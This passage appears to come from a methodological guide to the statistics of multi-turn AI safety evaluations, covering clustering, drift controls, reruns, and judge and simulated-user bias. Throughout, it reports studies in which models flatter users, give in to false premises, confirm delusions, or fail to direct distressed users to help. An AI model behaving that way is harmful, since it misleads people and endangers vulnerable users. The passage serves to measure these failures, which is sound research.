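Failing the stricter test does not prove that a finding is false either, because the stricter test misses more real effects. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.05 and two highly autocorrelated series, it found the effect as little as 28% of the time. There is some evidence that the findings that failed were less reliable on average. Ten of the 35 findings that had passed the stricter test held up in 36 conversations set aside for checking, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the ordinary test. These are small numbers from the same four users.

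The 46.2% is not a general error rate for conversation studies. Schessl applied the same procedure to three public collections of conversations between people and found failure rates of 0%, 0% and 5.3%. Each collection had at least 1,000 conversations, and the labels showed almost no tendency to persist from turn to turn. In a fourth collection, of counselling demonstrations, 4 of 21 findings failed a similar check. Resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances typically made the confidence intervals there about 1.7 times as wide.

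The figure also depends on choices made within the main study. Handling values missing at the start of conversations differently reduces it to 36.1%. Leaving out the dominant user raises a slightly different version of the figure from 47.8% to 67.5%.

The first version of *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), posted in April, had a headline figure of 42%, which is still in circulation, and described these findings as possibly "spurious". The revision replaces that figure and treats failure as a disagreement between two tests. It also softens the first version's claim that 26 of about 30 papers with turn-level statistics did not correct for dependence. In the revised audit of 30 papers, 20 had no relevant tests, five ignored dependence, four dealt with it partly and one fully.

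### When a shared level helps

Clustering does not always reduce the information that turns carry. When a study compares two conditions within each conversation, anything that raises or lowers the scores of the whole conversation affects both conditions equally and cancels out.

Suppose the team compares the second half of each of model A's conversations with the first half. Treating the 480 turns as independent gives a standard error of 0.183 for the difference, which is too large. A bad scenario or an unlucky rerun raises the scores in both halves, so its effect cancels out of the difference. Only the turn variance of 2.5 remains, and the correct standard error is 0.144. The design effect is 0.625, which is 1 minus the intraclass correlation of 0.375.

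*Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that the same correlation can make a comparison more or less precise. Its example has 343 patients across ten hospitals, with a quarter of the patients in one group and the rest in another, and an intraclass correlation of 0.10. The design effect was 0.91 when every hospital had a similar mix of the two groups, 1.48 when the mix varied widely, and 4.28 when each hospital had patients from only one group. Comparing early turns with late ones is like the first case, since every conversation has both, while comparing models is like the last, since each conversation has only one model.

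The cancellation removes only what the two halves share. If some conversations get worse and others improve, that variation remains in the comparison. Autocorrelation can remain too, and ten consecutive turns that resemble their neighbours carry less information than ten independent ones.

Shared scenarios can still make a comparison between models more precise. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered the same prompts, so enlarging the standard errors to account for clustering by prompt would have moved them in the wrong direction.

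Using the same scenarios for both models helps more when the scenarios that are difficult for one model are also difficult for the other. With the variances above, the standard error for the difference between models A and B would be 0.55 if scenario difficulty were uncorrelated between the models and 0.23 if it were perfectly correlated. The eight differences listed earlier give a standard error of 0.50, so the team gained very little precision by using the same scenarios.

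## Designing a test that can isolate drift

Comparing the second half of each conversation with the first can give a precise estimate of how much a model's scores change, but it does not show why they change. The earlier conversation may have altered the model's behaviour, which would be drift, or the user may just be saying more alarming things by then. Measuring drift therefore requires comparing a model's score on a message after a particular conversation with its score on the same message without that conversation, or after a different one.

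Some researchers use "drift" differently. *Drift No More?* (2025) compares a model with a reference model that sees the same growing history, and finds that the gap between their predictions does not keep widening. If both models changed in the same way, this measure would show no drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studies changes caused by retraining a model, which is a separate problem.

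### Four measures

Suppose model A's average score in the running example rises steadily from 3.65 at turn 1 to 5.55 at turn 20. The slope, or average change per turn, is 0.1 points. Turns 1 to 10 average 4.1 and turns 11 to 20 average 5.1, so the late-minus-early difference is 1.0 points.

Both measures hide the shape of the change. If the scores had stayed at 4.1 for ten turns and then jumped to 5.1, the difference would still be 1.0 and the fitted slope would be 0.075. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) gives a real example from 100-turn dialogues in which models tracked quantities such as a budget or warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, and stayed there. But the drop from turns 1–50 to turns 51–100, at the same difficulty, was only 12 percentage points, because most of the loss came early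 in the first half. Plotting the scores before choosing a summary can reveal such patterns.

A third measure is the time to first failure, such as the first reply that scores 7 or more. It suits cases where one bad reply is enough to matter, but it is easy to misread because the cumulative failure rate rises with conversation length even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. If a model has a constant 5% chance of failing at every turn, 23% of conversations will contain a failure by turn 5 and 64% by turn 20.

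To look for drift, an analyst needs the hazard, the risk of failing at a given turn among conversations that have not yet failed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates this with a logistic regression that gives each step its own baseline risk. Observation stops at step 20, and runs that have not failed by then count as censored.

The cumulative failure rate can look very different from the failure rate among conversations still going. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user insists on a false belief or a stereotype for up to 25 turns, and the run stops when the evaluated model gives in. On 100 questions with false premises, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 25% by turn 5, and on 45%, 53%, 58% and 65% by turns 10, 15, 20 and 25. But of the conversations still going at the start of each five-turn block, the model gave in during that block in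 25%, 27%, 15%, 11% and 17%. These figures show no sign that the model became easier to sway as the conversation went on. Longer tests still find failures that short ones miss, as on the stereotype questions, where the same model never gave in during the first five turns but had done so on 20% by turn 25.

The fourth measure is the reply to one fixed test message at several depths. In the running example, the team could save a copy of each conversation after 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns, add the same message to every copy and score the reply. They would then discard the message and reply so that the model doesn't see them at the next depth. For model A this takes 24 × 4 = 96 extra replies, plus some with no history. Nicholls and colleagues used this approach with their injected history.

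This is the only one of the four measures that keeps the wording of the prompt the same, but the prompt's meaning can still change. "Should I tell my doctor about this?" is a different question after 20 turns about secret messages than after 20 turns about a sore knee, so the prompt should make sense on its own.

### Harder prompts at later turns

Scripts in this field usually escalate, as Au Yeung and colleagues' do. The message at turn 18 is then a harder prompt than the one at turn 3, so a model given each message without the earlier turns could still score worse at turn 18. Worsening scores may therefore not be an effect of conversation length. Şenol raises the same problem for reasoning tasks, where later questions may be harder than earlier ones.

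In a live conversation, the model's earlier replies can affect the prompts it gets later. If model A's praise encourages the simulated user to stop taking medication, model A has partly caused the harder prompt at turn 18. That effect should count towards the total harm from a long conversation. But to test whether the model itself responds differently after a long conversation, a team needs to exclude the effect by holding the prompt constant.

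### Controls for the competing explanations

Suppose model A's replies average 3.9 at turn 3 and 5.4 at turn 18. The team takes the turn-18 message from each conversation and sends it again after different histories.

| What model A sees before the turn-18 message | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original turns 1 to 17 | 5.4 |
| Nothing | 4.7 |
| 17 turns of the same length about gardening | 4.6 |
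| Everything the user had said, in one message | 5.0 |
| The original 17 turns in shuffled order | 5.2 |
| The original turns 13 to 17 only | 5.3 |

The message scores 4.7 even without the conversation history, so much of the rise from 3.9 reflects a harder prompt. Adding the history raises the score by another 0.7, which prompt difficulty can't explain because the message is the same.

Length could still be responsible, since models may become less reliable as the text they process grows. The gardening conversation is a neutral history, which has the same length but none of the troubling content. It leaves the score almost unchanged, so length alone does not explain the 0.7. The team should use several neutral conversations, because the topic of gardening might itself affect the score.

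*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in 14 models, using prewritten messages that invite a model to agree when it should not. Placing a long, generic analytical text before the message slightly reduced such agreement, while placing a profile of the user there raised it by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations that revealed a user's personality also raised it, even when they came from a different user, which suggests that social content matters more than length.

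Putting everything the user said into one message tests whether the information alone is enough. Here the information accounts for 0.3 of the 0.7 points. The other 0.4 depends on something about the exchange, such as the model's own replies or the information arriving gradually.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, gave five models the same tasks in one message or spread over several turns. Spreading them out lowered the models' average scores by 0.14 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", which raised scores by only 0.027 on average. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.22 on function-calling tasks to a loss of 0.13 on coding. In 264 conversations, they also repeated the word to match each original reply's word count. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so shorter text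 does not seem to explain the gain, although the number of tokens could still differ.

Şenol deleted all the model's replies and kept the user's messages. On 48 maths problems, this raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90% and Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. Deleting replies also shortens the text, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the replies' content from the effect of their length.

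Shuffling the earlier turns, with each user message kept next to its reply, tests whether their order matters. In the table, shuffling lowers the score by only 0.2, so a gradual build-up explains little of the effect. The model could also be reacting to the shuffled conversation because it may read oddly. Truncating the history shows how much of the effect comes from recent turns, and here the last five produce most of it.

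Small differences in such a table may be noise. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model under the same conditions. If two sets of replies to the turn-18 message with no history differ by 0.1, the team should not interpret the 0.1 difference between the no-history and gardening conditions.

### A paired test of single-turn and multi-turn performance

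*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) paired short and long versions of three everyday tasks: keeping answers to five sentences, choosing the right software tool, and extracting the details of a restaurant booking. GPT-5 wrote about 100 dialogues for each version of each task, and nine mostly small or older models completed them.

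Average accuracy fell from 76% to 40% on the sentence limit and from almost 100% to 76% on choosing a tool. On bookings it fell from 98% to either 86% or 92%. The final figure is uncertain because the results for individual models do not match the total used in the significance test. The size of the drop varied widely between models. On the sentence limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 96% to 89%, and GPT-4o-mini from 93% to 24%.

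The p-values, some as small as about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴, greatly overstate the evidence. They come from McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one version succeeded and the other failed. The test treated the results for each task as 900 independent pairs, but these came from nine models answering the same 100 or so dialogues. The largest drops would probably still be significant after correcting for this.

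The short and long versions are also only loosely paired. GPT-5 generated them from separate instructions, so their final requests may have differed, and some of the drop could come from harder requests.

Accuracy on the sentence-limit task was 40% at 5 turns, 15% at 8 and 25% at 11, which is too erratic to show whether length alone is the main cause of failures. Myung concludes that it is not, partly because accuracy peaked at 96% in ten-turn dialogues, but that figure comes from the tool task. Accuracy in choosing a tool fell from 98% when a dialogue involved two tools to 64% when it involved five, which is clearer evidence that distractions matter.

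### Conversations that end early

Average scores can change with depth because some conversations end earlier than others. Suppose 12 of model A's 24 conversations score 7 at every turn and the other 12 score 3, where higher is worse. The average at turn 1 is 5.0. If the simulated user stops after seeing a serious failure, as in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 8 of the 12 bad conversations might be over by turn 15. The average of the 16 that remain is (4 × 7 + 12 × 3)/16 = 4.0. The model appears to improve by a full point, although the scores within each conversation stayed the same.

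Comparing the same 16 conversations at both turns gives 4.0 each time and removes the false trend, but the result then applies only to conversations that reach the later turn. It is better to run every conversation to a fixed length where possible.

The same thing can happen to hazards. In *SPINE*, the questions on which a model gives in easily drop out first, so a falling risk does not show that the model becomes more resistant. Injected histories have a similar problem. When Moore and colleagues varied the amount of earlier conversation in *DelusionEval*, they kept only samples with exactly that many earlier messages available, so the deepest samples come from later points in longer conversations.

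### Scores near the ends of the scale

A model that already scores close to 10, the worst possible score, has little room to get worse. Suppose a long conversation worsens both models' replies by the same amount, equal to two points on a scale with no upper limit. Model B goes from 4 to 6, but model A starts at 9 and stops at 10, so model A appears to drift half as much.

Percentages have the same problem. Doubling the odds of a harmful reply raises a 50% rate to 67%, but a 95% rate only to 97%.

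A pilot can be used to find test messages on which models score near the middle of the scale. Şenol first tested each model on single questions, set the difficulty separately for each model, and dropped task types that were too easy or too hard. This leaves room for scores to rise or fall, but the models no longer get the same questions, so their raw accuracy is not comparable.

### Transcripts chosen because they were harmful

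Researchers often start from bad transcripts, for instance to see whether a new safety instruction would have helped. Some of those transcripts were bad partly by chance, so the next replies will usually be better even if nothing changes (regression to the mean).

Suppose the team picks conversations in which one of model A's replies scored very badly. These replies average 8.6, which is 4.0 points above the model's mean of 4.6. With the intraclass correlation of 0.375 from the last section, another reply from the same conversations would score about 4.6 + 0.375 × 4.0 = 6.1. The team could therefore add a safety instruction that has no effect and still see an improvement of 2.5 points.

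The remedy is to generate new replies from the same transcripts without the instruction and use those as the comparison. Li and colleagues did this for part of their study. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than it did with the whole task in one message, then replaced one earlier reply at a time and reran the rest. Scores averaged 0.148 higher than in the original results. On 40 conversations with one model, they also reran the later turns without replacing anything, and the gain from replacement over those reruns was 0.085. The gap between the two figures is not a direct estimate of regression to the mean, because they cover different sets of conversations, but the second is the safer estimate of the replacements' effect.

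They also found that at least one replacement helped in 64% of the 237 conversations. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, so some conversations would have improved by luck. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 72% gave the same type of result in all three runs, even with sampling randomness set to zero.

### "Lost in Delusion": a matched design

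In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to a distressed user with and without delusions. They collected 40 reports of real cases and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn their recurring features into 30 fictional personas. Ten become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, eleven believe it is sentient, and nine believe they have a spiritual mission.

Another language model played each persona in live 16-turn conversations. The user begins with casual requests, then expresses mild distress, moderate distress and finally thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The pace varies across three trajectories. One gives each phase four turns, one stays longer in mild distress and one stays longer in moderate distress. The harm phase takes up the last four turns in all three.

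Each persona went through every trajectory twice, once with a delusion and once with distress only. Both versions began with the same casual turns. With six models, this gave 30 × 3 × 2 × 6 = 1,080 conversations for the main comparison, out of 4,200 in the whole study. A judge model scored every reply on whether it confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or directed the user towards help. Its agreement with human raters on these measures was good, at 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

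In the delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for the three smaller open models. In conversations without a delusion, every model stayed below 6%. During the harm phase, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of the distress-only conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%.

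The models seemed to detect the distress. When asked to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate, the highest level available, in at least 88% of harm-phase turns in both versions. On average, the pace of the conversation had no detectable effect.

Aquilina and colleagues analysed the scores with mixed-effects models that gave each persona and each conversation its own average level. Across all evaluated models, a delusion multiplied the odds of directing the user to help by 1.62 in the mild phase and by about 0.63 in the harm phase. These estimates assume that a delusion has the same effect on every evaluated model and every persona, but in the matched pairs the effect varied between models. In the harm phase, the share of replies that directed the user to help was 30 percentage points lower with a delusion for OLMo-3-7B and 8 points higher for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Haiku 4.5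 scored 100% in both versions, so a delusion could not have raised its share.

The researchers also tested seven changes to the models' instructions on the four open models. Only one, which had the model first check for delusional beliefs and write itself advice on how to respond, significantly reduced the confirmation of delusions in delusional conversations. The researchers point out that the simulated user reacts to every reply, so these comparisons mix the effect of the instruction with the effect of the different conversation that follows. Replaying fixed conversation histories under each instruction would separate the two effects.

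Matching makes this good evidence that delusional framing affects the weaker models. Delusional messages were about 7 to 10 words longer, but the drop in referrals to help during the harm phase remained after the researchers adjusted for length and vocabulary. However, each combination of persona, trajectory, version and model was run only once, so the study cannot show how much results would vary between runs.

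It is much weaker evidence about drift. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that models build up "narrative debt", meaning that each delusional claim they leave unchallenged makes them less likely to intervene later. In a subset of 50 matched pairs, delusional conversations with longer runs of unchallenged claims did have fewer referrals to help (a correlation of −0.44). But those pairs came from all six models, and the models that accepted the most delusional claims also intervened least, so the correlation could reflect differences between models. The harm phase also always falls in turns 13 to 16, so the effect of conversation length can't be separated from the effect of more severe messages. Separating them would require some conversations to reach the harm phase at turn 5 and others at turn 13.

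## Rerunning conversations and changing the judge or simulated user

Aquilina and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not tell how much of a score was due to chance. Reruns can measure this, but only the variation that comes from random word choice within one scenario. They don't show how scores would differ on scenarios the team never wrote, and any peculiarity of the judge or the simulated user affects every rerun.

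### Three kinds of rerun

The rerun that takes the least compute regenerates one reply and keeps everything before it fixed. If the team saves one of model A's conversations after turn 17 and generates ten replies to the message at turn 18, the spread of their scores shows how much that reply varies, but not how often model A would have reached that point. With an injected history, this is usually the only rerun available.

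A team can also branch a conversation midway by letting both sides continue from a saved copy. This can help find where the conversation went wrong. Suppose model A praises the user's theory at turn 3 and the rest of the conversation averages 7 on the harm scale. The team runs ten continuations from just before that reply and ten from just after it. If the averages for the first ten range from 3 to 7 and those for the second ten are all close to 7, the praise probably led to the high scores. Branches share their early turns, so ten of them form a cluster and provide less information than ten separate conversations.

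Rerunning the whole conversation captures the most variation. In a live design, the simulated user's messages vary too, and a small difference at turn 2 changes what the model and the simulated user read at turn 3.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such reruns diverge. In its benchmark, a simulated user presses a model over five turns. Some scenarios test for sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or flattery), and others test whether the model acknowledges what users share about themselves. Most failures in the second set are cold or dismissive replies. The researchers ran 200 scenarios three times with each of three models, and a language model compared the transcripts in pairs. Only 2% of the 1,797 pairs were essentially the same conversation. In 38% of the sycophancy pairs and 24% of the others, the evaluated model differed in the behaviour being tested.

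The comparing model attributed 69% of the divergences to the simulated user, 21% to the evaluated model and 10% to both. Much of the evaluated model's apparent randomness may therefore come from the simulated user.

Tighter instructions for the simulated user reduce this variation but also narrow the range of conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their simulated user fixed objectives at certain turns, such as contesting the model's last reply. Pairs of repeated conversations then differed on 6.1% of the objectives they covered, compared with 18.9% without the fixed turns.

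### More reruns or more scenarios

The usual starting point for this choice is Miller, who split the variance of a test score into two parts. One part comes from which questions are in the test, and the other from the model's varying answers to the same question. With n questions and K answers to each,

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part of the variance, which comes from variation among a model's answers to the same question. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, so the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

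In the running example, scenarios take the place of questions and reruns the place of answers. The variance between scenarios is 1.0. The average of a 20-turn conversation varies between reruns with a variance of 0.5 + 2.5/20 = 0.625. For model A's average over scenarios in general, this gives:

| Scenarios | Reruns of each | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.451 |
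| 8 | 3 | 24 | 0.389 |
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 0.357 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.260 |

With eight scenarios, going from 3 to 30 reruns of each requires 216 more conversations and lowers the standard error by 0.032. Spreading the original 24 conversations over 24 scenarios lowers it by 0.129 without adding any. Even unlimited reruns of the eight scenarios would leave the standard error at 0.354.

New scenarios cost money because somebody has to write and check them. A standard result for two-stage sampling gives the best number of runs per scenario as √[(cost of a scenario / cost of a conversation) × (0.625/1.0)]. If a scenario costs as much as ten conversations, this gives 2.5, so two or three runs are sensible. If it costs the same as one conversation, the team should run each scenario once.

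Since Miller, several researchers have measured how much repetition helps in practice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 among repeated scores on a coding benchmark. At 0.59, unlimited repetition could shrink the standard error by at most 23%, and at 0.95 by less than 3%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a budget among questions, prompt wordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan used every available question before varying the wording.

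In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) repeat only some tasks and use the disagreement between those runs to bound the error. On a coding benchmark with a budget of 1,100 outputs, their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

These results come from tasks with short exchanges and checkable answers. Long, live conversations have more opportunities to diverge, and the voice-agent benchmark EVA-Bench found more variation between reruns than between scenarios. A pilot is a better guide to rerun variation than any of these figures.

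Reruns also help more when the team compares two models on the same scenarios, because some of the variation between scenarios cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons the noise from varying answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose scenario difficulty has a correlation of 0.8 between models A and B, and both have the variances above. With eight scenarios, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 with one run per model, 0.32 with three and 0.23 with thirty. Running 24 scenarios once gives 0.26, so new scenarios are still a better use of 24 conversations per model than reruns, but by a smaller margin.

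### When reruns are needed

If the claim concerns only the eight scenarios, as with a company's fixed release list, reruns are the only source of extra evidence. Increasing the number of reruns from three to thirty would lower the standard error for model A from 0.161 to 0.051.

Finding rare failures also requires reruns. If 5% of conversations from one scenario contain a severe failure, three reruns have a 14% chance of including at least one and thirty have a 79% chance. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) distinguishes finding such failures from estimating an average failure rate. A few attempts at each of many prompts can give a good estimate of the overall rate and still miss many of the prompts that sometimes fail. The paper's method tests every prompt a few times, ranks those with no failures so far by how likely they are to have hidden ones,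 and uses the remaining budget on the highest-ranked prompts.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 samples. That range is a useful guide for moderately common failures, but a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 samples.

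The team also needs reruns to separate chance from real differences between scenarios, but only for some scenarios. With 24 conversations, it could run 15 scenarios once and three scenarios three times. The standard error for scenarios in general would be 0.294, slightly larger than the 0.260 from running 24 scenarios once each, and the three repeated scenarios would provide a rough estimate of the rerun variance.

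The reruns by Pulipaka and colleagues show that averages can be stable when individual results are not. Only 49% to 62% of the sycophancy scenarios, depending on the model, received the same pass or fail verdict all three times. Yet each model's overall failure rate varied by only 3 to 5 percentage points across the runs, and the three models kept the same ranking. Chance would produce roughly this result, because lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out over 100 scenarios. The other test was less stable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 11%, 15% and 22% of the same 100 scenarios in three repeats, so one repeat could give twice the failure rate of another.

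A single transcript, however striking, is therefore weak evidence about how a model usually handles a scenario. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

### Why temperature zero or a fixed seed does not solve the problem

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next piece of text. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed makes runs more alike, so a team might hope to avoid reruns.

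Neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of zero guarantees identical output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers process requests in batches, so other requests in the batch can slightly alter the calculation, and that they often send successive requests to different hardware. The probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned after a one-letter prompt fluctuated over two weeks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI promises only "(mostly) consistent output" with a fixed seed, and warns against treating temperature zero as a guarantee. Some models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

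For a single reply, the remaining variation may be small. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which studied when models refuse requests, found that one run of a small Llama model matched the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Small differences have more chances to matter in a long conversation. If each reply had a 2% chance of coming out differently, about a third of 20-turn conversations would differ in at least one reply.

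Perfect repeatability would not help much either, because the team would have only one of the many conversations the model could produce at its normal settings. Miller shows that lowering the temperature can even make an average less precise. In one example, a model's chance of answering true-or-false questions correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. Its answers to the same question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and no number of reruns can reduce that. In another example, the average score also shifts, from 67% to 75%.

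Reruns can also be identical because the service that passes requests to the models has saved the earlier responses and returns them again. Anand found that this had at first happened for 99.8% of repeated requests. Anyone who had not checked the response identifiers would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### One judge for every conversation

The running example has 48 conversations but only one judge. If that judge scores every reply half a point too high, the average will be half a point too high however many conversations there are. The judge, the simulated user and the version of each model are all factors, like scenario, but most studies have only one level of each, so adding conversations doesn't average out their effects.

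If a judge is equally harsh to both models, its harshness biases each score but cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. The comparison is also biased if the judge favours one model, perhaps because it scores that model's tone more highly.

Both problems appear in *CyclicJudge*, which had five models judge their own and one another's ten-turn therapy sessions in MindEval. Qwen 2.5 7B's sessions averaged 3.26 out of 5 with Qwen itself as judge and 1.69 with Gemini 3 Flash. The 95% confidence intervals were only ±0.12 and ±0.08, because they reflected uncertainty from the choice of scenarios but not from the choice of judge. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Qwen as judge and lower with the other four. Still, four of the five judges ranked all the models in the same order.

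Anand worked out what a judge's preferences for particular models do to sample size, using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt. The analysis uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that, as the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains, asks how far a score would carry over to other acceptable conditions, such as other raters. Its main measure of reliability is the share of variance in the scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, this share can rise no higher than

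variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges' preferences for particular systems)

Neither quantity depends on the number of questions. The ceiling for MT-Bench was 0.60 across all nine judges, including one that was deliberately weak, and 0.80 across the six current judges. On another test, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match the reliability of two judges with 30.

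The same arithmetic applies to models A and B, whose difference of 0.8 had a standard error of 0.50 from the choice of scenarios and the reruns. Suppose that judges also differ in how far apart they place the two models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With one judge, the standard error for a claim that extends to other judges is √(0.50² + 0.40²) = 0.64. Quadrupling the number of scenarios would reduce it to 0.47, but adding more scenarios could never reduce it below 0.40. Using two judges and four times as many scenarios would reduce it to 0.38.

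Having the same judge score the conversations again does not reveal this problem. Bentley (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had four language models score 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, each model's repeated scores agreed at 0.92 to 0.98, but agreement between the four models was only 0.78. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge's scores did not change on a second pass, giving a reliability of 1.000. A judge with consistently wrong scores would have the same reliability, so the paper recommends varying the wording of the scoring instructions instead.

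A small check with repeated scoring is still worthwhile, because some judges give different verdicts on the same conversation. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran their judge three times on each of 240 conversations, all three verdicts agreed for only 82.5% of them.

*CyclicJudge* offers a remedy that requires no extra judging. Several judges take turns, so that each conversation gets one judge and each judge scores an equal share. Some judges are harsher on average than the panel's mean and others more lenient, and with equal shares these differences cancel out. In the running example, the team would also need to give each judge equal numbers of conversations from both models. Judges from different companies make a better panel, since Anand found about twice as much disagreement between model families as within them.

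Anand also found that the ceiling rose to 0.986, almost disappearing, when judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each separately. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the team would have to present each pair in both orders.

A panel of judges cannot correct a bias that all its members share, and only a comparison with people can reveal such a bias. In Bentley's study, all four judges agreed well with the clinicians' consensus, but each missed 15% to 23% of the ratings where that consensus was "high potential for harm".

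### One simulated user for every conversation

A simulated user affects the results earlier than a judge does, because it helps create the conversations. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested GPT-4o on a set of retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Claude Sonnet, although the older Sonnet and two other simulated users gave results similar to one another.

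*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too uniform, which made the tasks easier. Generally more capable models did not reliably simulate people more realistically.

Realism checks can also miss the faults that matter when comparing models. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user to give one model more favourable feedback. This changed the models' scores and ranks, but none of four existing methods for evaluating simulated users detected the bias.

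Pulipaka and colleagues tested how much the simulated user mattered by crossing three evaluated models with three simulated users, on 100 scenarios of each type. These are the failure rates:

| Evaluated model | Sycophancy, across three simulated users | Cold replies, DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Cold replies, Gemma-4-26B as user | Cold replies, GPT-6-Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38–42% | 17% | 25% | 42% |
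| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67–72% | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | 57–64% | 10% | 12% | 31% |

As the simulated user became more capable, sycophancy hardly changed, but cold-reply failures became much more common. In 28 scenarios where DeepSeek passed with the weakest simulated user and failed with the strongest, the researchers found that the strongest raised the emotional stakes and restated its feelings in later messages, which made a detached reply a clear failure.

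On each test, the three models ranked in the same order with every simulated user, although the order differed between the two tests. One simulated user was therefore enough to rank the models on a test, but reporting how often DeepSeek gives cold replies required several, because the rate ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the simulated user. All the scores came from one judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, which belongs to the same family as one of the evaluated models.

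*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that is more worrying for research on drift. In the experiment, 530 people talked to four versions of Llama models, and GPT-4o then played each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users recovered the overall ranking of the four versions. But when a language model scored every message for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, the people averaged 1.18 and the simulated users averaged 3.41.

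Kirk and colleagues then examined how each side's sycophancy predicted the other's in the next message, in conversations with at least three user messages. When human users became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply (coefficient 0.151), but when simulated users did, it tended to become less so (−0.084). The coefficient from model to user was 0.057 for both human and simulated users.

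A study of how models and users reinforce each other could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion by using simulated users, and more conversations would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. The finding is limited because GPT-4o was working from a simple profile, and newer methods may do better. About 90% of the scores for people were at the bottom of the scale, so the human estimate rests on a small range of behaviour. The analysis is also correlational, and the participants were not selected for being in distress. But emotional wellbeing showed one of the largest contrasts, with people's conversations varying most on that subject while the simulated ones stayed closely alike.

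### Crossing two judges and two simulated users

A small team can test for these problems on part of its data. In the running example, it could run four of the eight scenarios with a second simulated user, three times with each model. This requires 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 new conversations, in addition to the 24 it already has for those scenarios. Both judges then score all 48.

The team needs every combination. If it changed the judge and the simulated user together, it could not tell which of them had altered the result. Suppose the difference between the models (A minus B) comes out like this:

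| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Simulated user 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

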